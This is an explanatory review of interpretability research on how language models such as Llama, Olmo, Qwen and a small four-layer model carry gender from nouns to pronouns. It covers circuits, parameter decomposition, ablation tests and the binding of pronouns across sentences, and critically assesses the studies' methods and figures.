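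Veloso and Schütze also tested each circuit on the other's prompts. On prompts with factual nouns, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", the stereotype circuit recovered 87% of the model's behaviour and the factual-noun circuit recovered 88%. The gap was larger on stereotype prompts, such as those about nurses, where the factual-noun circuit recovered 75% and the stereotype circuit recovered 89%.

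They describe factual and stereotypical gender as "severely entangled" in these circuits. The circuits do overlap, but this doesn't show that the model stores the two kinds of gender in the same way. Every pronoun circuit has to end by raising the logit of "she" or "he", so the circuits should share late components even if their early ones differ. In Olmo-7B, for example, one neuron in the last layer separates "she", "her" and "herself" from words such as "spokesman" and "handsome", and it was important for predicting pronouns from names and from both kinds of noun. It looks like part of a mechanism for predicting "her" that can use several kinds of information.

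The circuit for predicting "female" or "male" after factual nouns recovered 85% of the pronoun behaviour on those nouns, while the pronoun circuit recovered only 32% of the "female" or "male" behaviour. Part of the reason may be that the first circuit is much larger, since a large circuit contains more of what any task needs. Comparing each circuit with random ones of the same size would show how much of the gap is due to size.

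Veloso and Schütze then removed the MLP neurons that contributed most to predicting "female" or "male" from a stereotype by setting their activations to zero. The table shows the average probability of the expected word as a share of the combined probability of that word, its opposite and a neutral word ("they" or "person"). For a stereotype, the expected word is the stereotyped one.

| Model | Neurons removed | Stereotypical prompts (%) | Factual prompts (%) |
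|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 67.7 | 91.5 |
| | 10 | 63.6 | 90.1 |
| | 50 | 47.0 | 79.9 |
| Olmo-7B | 0 | 63.7 | 90.1 |
| | 10 | 56.3 | 85.5 |
| | 50 | 56.3 | 82.8 |

Removing 50 neurons from Olmo caused a drop of about 7 percentage points on both stereotypical and factual prompts. In Llama, the drop was 21 points on stereotypical prompts and 12 on factual ones, so the damage was partly selective for stereotypical prompts. Llama preferred the expected word on every factual prompt with all neurons in place, but on only 90% of them without the 50 neurons.

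On Llama's stereotypical prompts, the ablation shifted probability to the neutral word, whose share rose from 3% to 29%, while the share of the opposite-gender word fell slightly. The ablation seems to have made the model less likely to produce a gendered word of either kind. This would look like a success on a benchmark that tests only for stereotypes, but Veloso and Schütze warn that such a benchmark would miss the loss of factual knowledge.

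### What a single axis leaves out

Most of these experiments treat gender as a line with "he" at one end and "she" at the other, which leaves no good place for "they". Suppose a gender value g adds g to the logit of "her", −g to the logit of "his" and nothing to the logit of "their". If g is 0, the three words tie. For any other value, "her" or "his" has a higher logit than "their", so no value of g makes "their" the best choice.

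The model could give "their" a constant advantage of 1. Then "their" would score highest whenever g is between −1 and 1, which is reasonable for someone whose gender the text leaves open. But the model would still predict "her" for a princess with g = 2, even if the text had just referred to her as "they". To continue with "their", the model needs information about the stated pronoun along another direction.

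The measurements have the same limitation because they compare only "she" and "he". If a component adds 3 to the logit of "they" and doesn't change the other two, the difference between "she" and "he" stays the same. Observable propagation from that difference would miss the component, and so would a search for one direction that swaps "he" and "she". Observable propagation could instead start from the logit of "they" minus the average of the other two. GKnow includes a neutral word, but Veloso and Schütze otherwise kept to two genders, partly because the models they used rarely predict neutral pronouns. They also count names as factual gender, which they acknowledge can be inaccurate and which would be arbitrary for a name like Alex.

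*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for separate sets of feminine, masculine and neutral neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On its larger dataset, most of the neurons it found were in the first one to three layers. Each sentence in that dataset contained a gendered or neutral noun and a matching pronoun, so neurons this early may simply respond to particular words like "she" or "they".

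To test the neurons, the researchers asked the models to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral form while switching off the neurons for the other two forms. The effects were small. When the target was feminine, the share of feminine words in Llama's output rose by 0.89 percentage points. When the target was neutral, the share of neutral words rose by 0.22 points in Qwen but fell by 0.31 points in Llama. Neutral language was the hardest to control, and none of the methods they compared fully succeeded on their smaller dataset. These neurons therefore don't yet explain how a model would continue with "their" after "The technician said they lost".

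## How gender gets from "princess" to "her"

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers traced gender through language models in increasing detail. The early studies identified whole attention heads and MLP layers that matter for gender. The latest study follows the princess prompt from one read or write direction to the next.

### Earlier attempts

At a hackathon in January 2023, Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete rhetorical questions such as "Mary is nice, isn't" with the right pronoun. They used ACDC, a program that tests the connections between components one at a time and removes the unnecessary ones. It switches off a connection by replacing its value with the value from a baseline prompt. Their baseline replaced the name with "That person", which doesn't indicate a gender. The resulting circuit performed 65% as well as the full model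 and used only 5% of the possible pairs of a head and a token position.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who judged the projects, thought the 5% figure made the circuit look smaller than it was. Most tokens in the prompt probably have no bearing on the pronoun, so the heads at those positions drop out of the circuit automatically. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens and only three matter. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes 1,440 head-position pairs, and 5% of them is 72. But only 432 pairs are at positions that matter, and 72 is about 17% of those.

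Nanda also objected to the baseline. "That person" differs from "Mary" in more than gender, so the circuit also includes the components that predict a pronoun and locate the name, which he guessed were a significant part of it. He would have used a name of the opposite gender, because both prompts would then need those components and comparing them would isolate the ones that carry gender. "The princess lost" and "The prince lost" are matched in this way.

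Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias in an English Language Model*, compared sentences with opposite genders. They used 5,083 sentences with forms like "The nurse said that", which GPT-2 small tends to continue with "she". In each sentence's partner, "man" replaced an occupation that people associate with women, or "woman" replaced one they associate with men. They then swapped head outputs at the last position between partners and measured the effect on "he" and "she". They chose heads using three methods: swapping one head at a time, running ACDC, and training a mask over all heads at once. Five of the top ten heads were the same for all three methods, and most of the heads were in the last four layers.

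They suggest that these heads move gender information from the occupation to the end of the sentence. Some heads must do so, since the last word is the same in both sentences. But a late head could also have an effect by attending to the last word and responding to gender information that an earlier head had already moved there. The results also depend on the choice of sentences. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues found the important heads in GPT-2's middle layers, using sentences that require working out whom a pronoun refers to.

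Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, included the MLP layers and looked at every position. They applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL and to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using 1,000 sentences like "The nurse is crying because". The method takes three runs:

1. Run the model normally, record its internal values, and note the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she".
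2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings. On average, this shrank the gap by 0.229 in GPT-2 XL and 0.354 in GPT-J.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore some of the recorded values at one position, and measure how much of the gap comes back.

Restoring values helped most in the early MLP layers at the last token of the occupation and in the late attention layers at the last token of the sentence. Cai and colleagues then restored the stream while holding the MLP outputs at their noisy values. Restoring early layers now had almost no effect, while restoring late layers worked about as well as before. They conclude that early MLPs produce the gender information at the occupation and that late attention carries it to the end of the sentence.

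The noise has the same drawback as "That person", because it destroys all the information about the nurse. Restoring a value at "nurse" brings back the occupation along with its gender, so the experiment can't show that the early MLPs process gender specifically. The researchers also restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time, so the location is approximate. In GPT-2 XL, unlike the other model, some late MLPs also contributed.

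Still, the results suggest that in the princess prompt, an early MLP adds gender information at the noun and a late attention layer copies it to the verb. But an MLP layer or attention head does many things at once, so a more detailed explanation requires looking at smaller components.

### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of their four-layer model with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. The model has 24 weight matrices in its layers, six in each. The method approximates every one of them as a sum

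W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a parameter subcomponent, a rank-one piece of the matrix. It takes the dot product of its input with the read direction v and outputs the write direction u scaled by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The researchers provided 38,912 subcomponents, of which the method used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered at each token position.

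To decide which subcomponents matter, the method trains a second network alongside them. This network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position. Multiplying the subcomponent by any number between g and 1 should leave the model's predictions unchanged. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 therefore has to stay as it is, while one with an importance of 0 should be removable, wholly or in part. Training pushes the importances down, so only subcomponents that the predictions depend on keep a high value.

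The result depends on which removals one tries. The least demanding test removes all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents together. Bushnaq and colleagues also remove random amounts of each and, in the "adversarial" part of the method, use gradients to search for the most damaging combination.

As an invented example, suppose "her" has a logit of 3. One subcomponent adds 4 to the logit of "the", and another subtracts 4, leaving it at 0. If these are the only two words, "her" has a probability of 0.95. Removing both subcomponents doesn't change this probability, so neither would seem to matter under the gentle test. The search would remove only the one that subtracts 4, and the probability of "her" would fall to 0.27. A list of important subcomponents can pass the search only if it includes the one that lowers the logit of "the".

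There is some evidence that the subcomponents reflect the model's own structure. When the researchers provided between half and four times the original number, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They also edited by hand a subcomponent in a late MLP that is active at the start of emoticons, replacing its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o". The model then predicted surprised faces. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers admit they picked a favourable case. In a hackathon project on the same model, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuning worked better once the author restricted it to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German.

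For the princess prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances, optimizing only for a high probability of "her" after "lost". This left 150 subcomponents. To measure how these influence each other, they used gradients weighted by each subcomponent's importance. They blocked the gradient through all other subcomponents so that they measured only direct connections, which can skip several layers.

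### From "princess" to "lost"

The strongest contribution to "her" comes through the following pathway. (Layers count from zero, so layer 3 is the last.)

1. At "princess", a subcomponent of the layer 0 MLP's input matrix reads the embedding.
2. A subcomponent of the same MLP's output matrix writes to the stream at "princess". It is active on female names and other words about women, but also in unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones.
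3. In layer 3, a subcomponent of the attention layer's value matrix reads what the MLP wrote at "princess".
4. A subcomponent of the attention layer's output matrix writes to the stream at "lost", where it raises the logit of "her".

Between the second and third steps, the information stays in the stream at "princess". How much of it reaches the value subcomponent depends on the virtual weight between the two subcomponents and on normalisation. According to the attributions, the value subcomponent's largest input comes directly from layer 0, although layers 1 and 2 could also have passed on the gender in another form or along another direction.

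The information moves from "princess" to the next position because layer 3 attends to the previous token. The key subcomponent involved is important on almost every token in ordinary text, and the query side is similarly unselective, so the attention doesn't depend on the previous word being "princess", or even a noun. The layer copies information from whatever word came before.

The researchers studied this previous-token behaviour in more detail in layer 1, where it depends mainly on one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. The model uses rotary embeddings, so this pair contributes

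a_Q a_K (u_Q · R u_K)

to the attention score. Here a_Q and a_K are the two activations, u_Q and u_K are the write directions, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. With both nearly always active, the contribution depends largely on distance, and it is greatest for the most recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

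These heads mostly read from different subspaces of the previous token's stream. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the heads can copy more together than a single head could, though the measurements only weakly support this. If layer 3 works the same way, gender is one of many things it copies from "princess" to "lost".

One could test this with "The princess suddenly lost", where "suddenly" comes right before "lost". The same pathway would carry little information about the princess's gender to "lost", unless an earlier layer had already copied it to "suddenly" or the attention reached back two tokens.

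To test whether the pathway matters, the researchers removed the attention output subcomponent from the last step and left the rest of the model intact. The top prediction changed from "her" to "his". So the write direction of this one subcomponent, out of about 10,000 in use, determines which pronoun ranks first. This also suggests that the model still favors a pronoun without it, as in the earlier example with four axes.

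In this four-layer model, the strongest pathway moves the gender only in the last attention layer, whereas in Llama 3.1, later positions seemed to have most of the information they needed by the middle of the network. The smaller model may gain little from moving the gender earlier, since one copying step is enough. Some of the other 150 subcomponents may also carry gender to "lost" sooner. Replacing the stream at "princess" with the one from "prince" just before layer 3 would show how much of the gender information had yet to be copied.

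Bushnaq and colleagues interpret the pathway as carrying "femaleness", though it could in principle carry something narrower, such as the identity of the word "princess". They ran a reduced circuit, containing little besides this pathway, on "The lady lost", and it also predicted "her", so the information isn't specific to princesses. But "princess" and "lady" are both female by definition, so the test doesn't show whether a stereotypically female word like "nurse" would use the same pathway.

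### The verb and the pronoun

The second-largest contribution to "her" comes from the layer 2 MLP at "lost". Subcomponents of the layer 0 MLP respond to verbs, and one of them reads the embedding of "lost" directly. These subcomponents feed a verb detector in layer 2, which responds to the word "like" only when it is used as a verb. The detector feeds another subcomponent that writes to the residual stream and raises the logit of "her".

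That last subcomponent also tends to be important when the model is predicting an object pronoun, such as "her" in "They lost her". In "The princess lost her crown", "her" is a possessive. English uses the same word for both, so the pathway can help with either, but it would presumably help less with "his", which can't be an object pronoun.

The two pathways run at different positions for most of the model, and neither uses the other's output. The layer 2 MLP adds its output to the stream at "lost" before the gender information arrives there in layer 3.

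### "Prince" and the default pronoun

For "The prince lost", the researchers found 160 subcomponents that matter for "his". Of these, 95 are also among the 150 from the princess prompt, at the same positions. The shared ones include the verb pathway but not the subcomponents that carry femaleness.

A different set of subcomponents leads from "prince" to "his", again through the layer 0 MLP and the layer 3 attention. These seem less specific to one gender, since they are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun by default and switches to "her" only if something marks the subject as female.

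Suppose "his" starts 1 logit ahead of "her", and femaleness adds 2 logits to "her". Then "her" leads by 1 after "princess". If we remove the femaleness, "his" leads by 1 again. After "prince", "his" leads by 1 without anything being added. In the four-axis example, by contrast, "prince" had a negative gender value, and removing the head left the two pronouns tied.

The removal experiment on the princess prompt fits this account well, since nothing in "The princess lost" favours "his". In a second test, the researchers ran the princess prompt using only six subcomponents taken from the prince prompt, and the model again predicted "his". This is weaker evidence, because they had selected those six for producing "his". It would help to run the prince prompt using only the corresponding six from the princess prompt. If the model predicted "her", each small circuit may just produce the word it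 was selected for.

These findings all come from one pair of sentences. A male default might also depend on the verb or on "crown" being a likely continuation, and it may simply reflect how often "his" follows such verbs in the training text.

### Six subcomponents or 150?

The researchers also made a list in the gentler way, by keeping as few subcomponents as possible while removing all the others together. The list for "her" had only six subcomponents, four from the gender pathway and two from the verb pathway. The table shows what happens to the predicted pronoun when they keep the subcomponents on a list and remove the rest in different ways.

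| | "her", 6 kept | "her", 150 kept | "his", 160 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.512 |
| All others removed | 0.895 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random amounts removed | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Most damaging removal found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 | 0.383 |

The six subcomponents do very well on the first two tests. They predict "her" more confidently than the full model does, both alone and when random amounts of the others remain. But some combinations of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents reduce the probability of "her" to almost nothing. The six are therefore enough to produce "her", but they don't include whatever normally keeps the model from predicting something else.

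The short list also leaves out how the gender gets to "lost", since it contains no query or key subcomponents. Without them, every attention score in layer 3 is zero (leaving aside any biases), so the heads attend equally to all three tokens. "Princess" gets a weight of one third, which is evidently enough for the six subcomponents to produce the right word without the previous-token behaviour that the full model relies on. In a prompt of 100 tokens, its weight would be 1%.

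The generalisation to "The lady lost" also looks weaker under a harder test. On that prompt, the six gave "her" a probability of 0.895 when everything else was removed, but only 0.275 when random amounts of everything else were removed.

A circuit that gives "her" a higher probability than the full model's 0.586 should raise suspicion. The full model gives "her" a lower probability because other subcomponents favour other words, and a circuit that reaches 1.000 lacks those subcomponents. The longer list has the same problem. The researchers looked for subcomponents that give "her" a high probability, so the list shows what the model needs to predict "her", but not why the full model gives it only 0.586.

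Random removals weren't enough to find a sound list either, because they rarely included the few combinations that do harm. A list made with them had 14 subcomponents, and the most damaging removal again lowered the probability of "her" to below 0.0005.

The comparison somewhat favours the longer list, because the researchers selected its members using the same kind of search that later tested it. Its length also depends partly on their choice of penalty for each additional subcomponent, which was stronger for "princess" than for "prince". So 150 isn't the true number of parts involved, and the difference between 150 and 160 means little. Even the 150 leave something out, since the worst removal lowers "her" from 0.586 to 0.443.

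A search for the worst case can also be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unrelated subcomponents each change the lead of "her" over its rival by 0.01 logits, because their directions aren't quite perpendicular to the direction that sets the lead. Half raise the lead and half lower it, so together they have no effect. Removing a random half typically changes the lead by about 0.16 logits. But removing exactly the 500 that raise it lowers it by 5, which makes "her" about 150 times less likely relative to its rival. It would be odd to call all 500 part of the pronoun circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues accept this point and say they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness a good explanation needs.

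### Closing a bracket

The gender pathway uses attention once, but the same model uses attention layers in series to handle brackets. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547, which requires information from the opening "<" three tokens back.

The researchers found 158 subcomponents that matter for this prediction, many of which specialise in brackets and similar symbols. Attention in layers 1, 2 and 3 carries information about "<" to "v", but the layers differ in how much they matter. The table shows the effect of removing each layer's relevant attention output subcomponents at "v" from the full model.

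| Removed | Probability of ">" | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | |
| Layer 1 | 0.015 | The top prediction becomes the end of the text |
| Layer 2 | 0.02 | ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279, "]" from 0.015 to 0.075 |
| Layer 3, except one | 0.498 | |

(The exception in layer 3 seems to set the general size of activations, and removing it ruins the prediction for that reason.)

In layer 1, "v" attends to "<" partly because of the general preference for recent tokens. A second key subcomponent responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and helps the model attend to them from further away. After this layer, the stream at "v" contains some information about the open bracket and being inside markup or code.

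In layer 2, the queries at "v" depend partly on what layer 1 wrote there. The keys at "<" respond to opening brackets and similar symbols, so layer 2 attends to "<" more specifically. This is Q-composition, in which an earlier head's output changes where a later head attends. Layer 2 then copies over more detail about the bracket. Without that detail, the model still predicts a closing bracket, but with much less certainty about which kind.

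The evidence that the two layers work in series comes mainly from the attributions. The removals show that the model needs both layers, but this would also be true if each layer independently supplied different information. Path patching from layer 1's output to layer 2's queries would test the connection directly.

The general preference for recent tokens led the researchers to check whether the model would also predict ">" immediately after "u", as it might if the attention doesn't depend on having just seen a comma. The model gave ">" a probability of 0.119 there, the highest of any token. It did not predict ">" after the comma, which makes sense because something has to follow a comma before the bracket can close.

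MLPs carry out the last steps. Removing one subcomponent of the layer 3 MLP lowered the probability of ">" to 0.158, and removing one in layer 2 lowered it to 0.243. Removing both lowered it to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead. The layer 2 subcomponent raises the probability of ">" directly but also feeds the layer 3 MLP, so these two also work partly in series.

### Circuits that passed easier tests

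The bracket prompt also provides the best evidence that gentle tests can mislead. The researchers took the layer 1 attention outputs off their list of 158 subcomponents. When they removed everything not on the list, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1.000, which made layer 1 seem unnecessary. When they used the most damaging removal instead, the probability fell to 0.021. An ordinary ablation, which involves no search for the worst case, agrees with the harder test. Removing just those layer 1 outputs from the otherwise intact model gave 0.015.

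Presenting the work on the LessWrong forum, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that it casts some doubt on the faithfulness of circuits found by most other methods. Many of these methods remove everything outside a circuit in only one way and check that the behaviour remains. Mathwin and Corlouer used this approach, and one of their circuits did the task better than the full model, much as the six subcomponents do. Veloso and Schütze likewise looked for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80% of a model's behaviour.

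This problem particularly affects comparisons between circuits. The longer lists for "her" and "his" share 95 subcomponents, or 44% of all those on either list. The shorter lists, with six subcomponents each, share none, so on their own they might suggest that the model handles the two prompts separately. A stricter test could therefore also change the overlaps that Veloso and Schütze measured between factual and stereotypical gender, but it is hard to guess in which direction because they used a different method and much larger circuits.

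The doubt is about how complete a circuit is. If removing a component from the full model changes the pronoun, that component matters, however researchers found it. The same is true of the heads that Chintam and colleagues identified, because swapping their outputs changed the full model's preference. The tests on GPT-2's name circuit had also already included a search for the removals that best exposed its gaps, which made them more demanding than the most lenient tests.

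The decomposition itself is not fully robust either. Bushnaq and colleagues tested it on ordinary text by letting the search for damaging removals run longer. The average KL divergence from the original predictions (zero if the predictions are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. So removing some sets of supposedly unneeded subcomponents drastically changes what the model predicts. Keeping only the subcomponents rated above zero also worsened the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

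They also say that they have followed only the strongest connections and don't understand the full set of 150. Their map of attributions shows how strongly one subcomponent influences another on this prompt, but nobody could compute the model's output from it. Some subcomponents seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input is positive or negative. This might be why the MLP output that carries femaleness is also active in scientific text.

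In the forum discussion, one of the researchers added that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if all of them were in use at every position. The previous-token behaviour that carries the princess's gender is in use at almost every position. If it consists of several such circuits, the decomposition may have merged them.

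## When several people and pronouns compete

In "The princess lost", the word that reveals the gender comes right before the verb, so a model can predict "her" by copying information from the previous token. Longer texts can mention several people with different pronouns. For example, a text might begin "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day." The next sentence says of a customer that "she had slept deeply". The last sentence is "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair", where the blank should contain "they". A model that copied gender from the word "technician" would probably choose "he", and one that repeated the latest pronoun would choose "she".

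In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) built RUFF, a dataset of over 5 million such texts, and tested 37 models on the task. Adding one sentence about a second person with a different pronoun lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. People get nearly 100% of these texts right.

Because a position can't attend to later ones, the stream at the first "technician" can't contain anything about "they". The model can first combine the two at "they", if a head there copies information from "technician". Researchers call this pairing binding. To fill the blank, the model then has to find the right pronoun again.

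### Binding by order of appearance

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced binding in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories about beliefs rather than pronouns. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must answer what Carla believes the cup contains. To do this, it has to link "coffee" to Carla and the cup.

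They propose that the model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. These labels are called ordering IDs, and the model uses them as follows:

1. Attention copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to "coffee". The stream there now holds "second character, second object" as well as "second drink".
2. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and attention brings their IDs to the last position.
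3. A head at the last position matches these IDs with the ones at "coffee" and copies "second drink".
4. A later head uses "second drink" to find "coffee" again and copies the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The IDs stored at the drink are the address, which enters the head's key. The matching IDs at the last position are the pointer, which enters its query. The information that the head copies through its OV matrix is the payload. In an induction circuit, an earlier head supplies only the key, whereas in a lookback, earlier heads have to copy the same reference to both the drink and the last position. This arrangement makes sense for a model that processes the story before the question, because it has to store the IDs before anything indicates which drink to retrieve.

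The researchers tested this account by swapping streams between stories, with 80 cases for each test. In one test, the second story puts Carla first and uses new drinks, so its answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the stream at the last position of this story into the original story, whose answer is "coffee". Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is not the answer to either story. A pointer to the first drink explains this, because beer is the first drink in the original story. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the stream at the last position contained the word itself.

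In another test, both stories had the same words but the opposite sentence order. Between layers 33 and 38, replacing each drink's stream with the same word's stream from the other story, where it had the other ID, switched the answer to the other drink.

The researchers also swapped the IDs at the characters and objects. The swap alone had little effect, because the address and the pointer both changed and still matched. When they also froze the streams at the drinks, so that only the pointer changed, the answer switched to the other drink. This worked between layers 20 and 34.

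Swapping one position at a time can therefore miss a lookback. In stories that state whether one character can see the other, swapping only that statement or only the question and answer had no effect between layers 24 and 31, but swapping both together changed the answer.

Models probably don't rely only on order of appearance. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters combine three ways of retrieving bound information on ten binding tasks. One of these uses a direct pointer to the item itself. Smaller models may bind less reliably. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of the stories correctly when neither character could see the other, compared with 72% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 52% for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

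If lookbacks also handle pronouns, the stream at "they" should contain an address for the technician, and the position that predicts the answer should contain a matching pointer.

### Binding, recency and stereotype

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked inside ten models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 families. They considered three mechanisms, which give three different answers for the technician:

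- Binding retrieves the pronoun that the text used for the technician, "they".
- Recency repeats the latest pronoun in the story, "she".
- Stereotype uses the pronoun the model associates with the occupation, usually "he".

Each prompt was a multiple-choice question that listed "he", "she" and "they" in random order after the text with the blank. The researchers compared the model's scores for these three words at the end of the prompt.

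With a second person in the text, accuracy fell from 90% to 49% in Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 93% to 82% in Qwen2.5-72B. Some models also favoured one pronoun. In texts with two people, Llama-3.1-8B was right 97% of the time when the answer was "they" and 24% when it was "she". Qwen2.5-7B was right 90% of the time for "he" and 4% for "they".

Trinley and colleagues determined each model's stereotypes by testing which pronoun it preferred for 60 occupations without context. For two of the models, the "stereotype" is little more than a default pronoun: OLMo-2-1B preferred "he" for every occupation, including "nurse", and OLMo-2-7B preferred "she" for nearly all, including "engineer" and "firefighter".

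### Swapping each mechanism

Trinley and colleagues looked for the mechanisms in the residual streams of the six models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns a subspace to swap between two prompts. The score is the share of swaps after which the model chooses the pronoun the mechanism predicts.

At the best layer for each mechanism, the scores ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, and no mechanism was strongest in every model. The researchers take differences in the best layer as a first sign that the mechanisms are separate. This evidence is weak because the paper's text and tables give different best layers for several models, including OLMo-2-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three mechanisms had the same best layer.

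Two mechanisms can also score well just because they predict the same pronoun. The researchers therefore built three datasets of 14,400 cases each. In each dataset, two mechanisms agree on the pronoun for the source prompt (which supplies the new information), and this isolates the third. For example, if the source prompt calls the technician "he", binding and stereotype both predict "he", while recency may predict "she".

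They then froze one subspace per mechanism and tested each one on all three datasets. The table shows the scores for two models. Guessing among three pronouns would score about 0.33.

| Model and subspace | Binding and stereotype agree | Recency and stereotype agree | Binding and recency agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, binding | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stereotype | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
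| Qwen2.5-7B, recency | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, binding | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stereotype | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recency | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

In Qwen, the binding and stereotype subspaces score high on the same dataset and low on the other two, while the recency subspace scores low on that dataset and high on the others. The pattern is weaker in Llama. Trinley and colleagues conclude that binding and stereotype behave like one overlapping subspace and that recency is distinct.

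Similar scores don't show that two subspaces share directions, though. Measuring the angles between them would test this directly, at least in Llama, where both are in the same layer. The scores also depend heavily on the training prompts. In Qwen, a binding subspace trained on the first dataset scored 0.96 on that dataset, while the frozen one in the table scored 0.32.

The datasets raise another problem. In the examples that the paper prints, the two prompts have the same occupation and, according to their labels, the same latest pronoun. Only the technician's stated pronoun differs. If the other cases are similar, swapping recency or stereotype transfers nothing new, and it counts as a success whenever the model would have given the expected answer anyway. The paper doesn't report how often the unmodified models do so. (The printed source prompts also leave out the second person, whose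 pronoun some of the recency labels depend on.)

### Combining the three mechanisms

Since no mechanism dominated, Trinley and colleagues fitted a formula that combines all three. For each of the ten models, they fitted it to the pronoun probabilities after swapping the whole stream vector rather than a learned subspace. A pronoun's logit is the sum of a binding weight, a recency weight and a stereotype weight, each included only if its mechanism predicts that pronoun. The recency and stereotype weights can differ between pronouns, so each model has seven weights.

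Suppose the weights for the technician prompt are 0.5 for binding, 1.5 for recency and 1 for stereotype. Then "they" has a logit of 0.5, "she" 1.5 and "he" 1, and softmax gives them probabilities of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31.

The paper's summary states that the mixture accounts for 91–99.5% of the models' behaviour. The figure is the Jensen–Shannon similarity between the formula's probabilities and the measured ones, where 1 means they are identical. It isn't a share of correct predictions, and it can be high even when the formula and the model favour different pronouns. If a model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40%, and the formula gives the reverse, the similarity is still 0.97.

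| Model | All three | Without binding | Without recency | Without stereotype | Binding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.949 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.959 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.962 | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.700 |

Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency and stereotype matter most, and that binding contributes little or even adds noise. But in Gemma-2-27B, removing binding lowers the similarity as much as removing stereotype does. Setting the binding weight to zero turns the full formula into the one without binding, so with the best weights the full formula can't fit the same data worse. It did worse in OLMo-2-13B, so either the fitting stopped short of the best weights or the researchers tested the formula on different data. The paper doesn't describe a separate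 test set.

The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy. For Qwen2.5-72B, removing binding lowers the similarity only from 0.964 to 0.962. Yet this model answers 82% of the two-person questions correctly. In these questions, recency always gives the wrong pronoun and a stereotype gives the right one only when it matches the text, so the model must be using the technician's stated pronoun somehow. The formula may not capture this because it describes what models do after a swap, which can differ from what they normally do.

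### Two copying routes

Trinley and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that bring the pronoun to the answer position. They started from a 2025 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, which found that some heads copy exact tokens while others copy whole words as concepts. For pronouns, concept-level copying would retrieve the technician and the pronoun as a unit, while token-level copying would repeat the latest pronoun.

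To find the heads, the researchers ran prompts with the technician's sentence before the customer's and after it. They copied one head's output at the last position from one run to the other and measured the change in the probability of a pronoun. Then they set the highest-scoring heads to zero, one after another, on 50 new prompts. These are the results for the concept-level heads:

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change with random heads |
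|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

A few heads clearly matter in most of these models. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the selected heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

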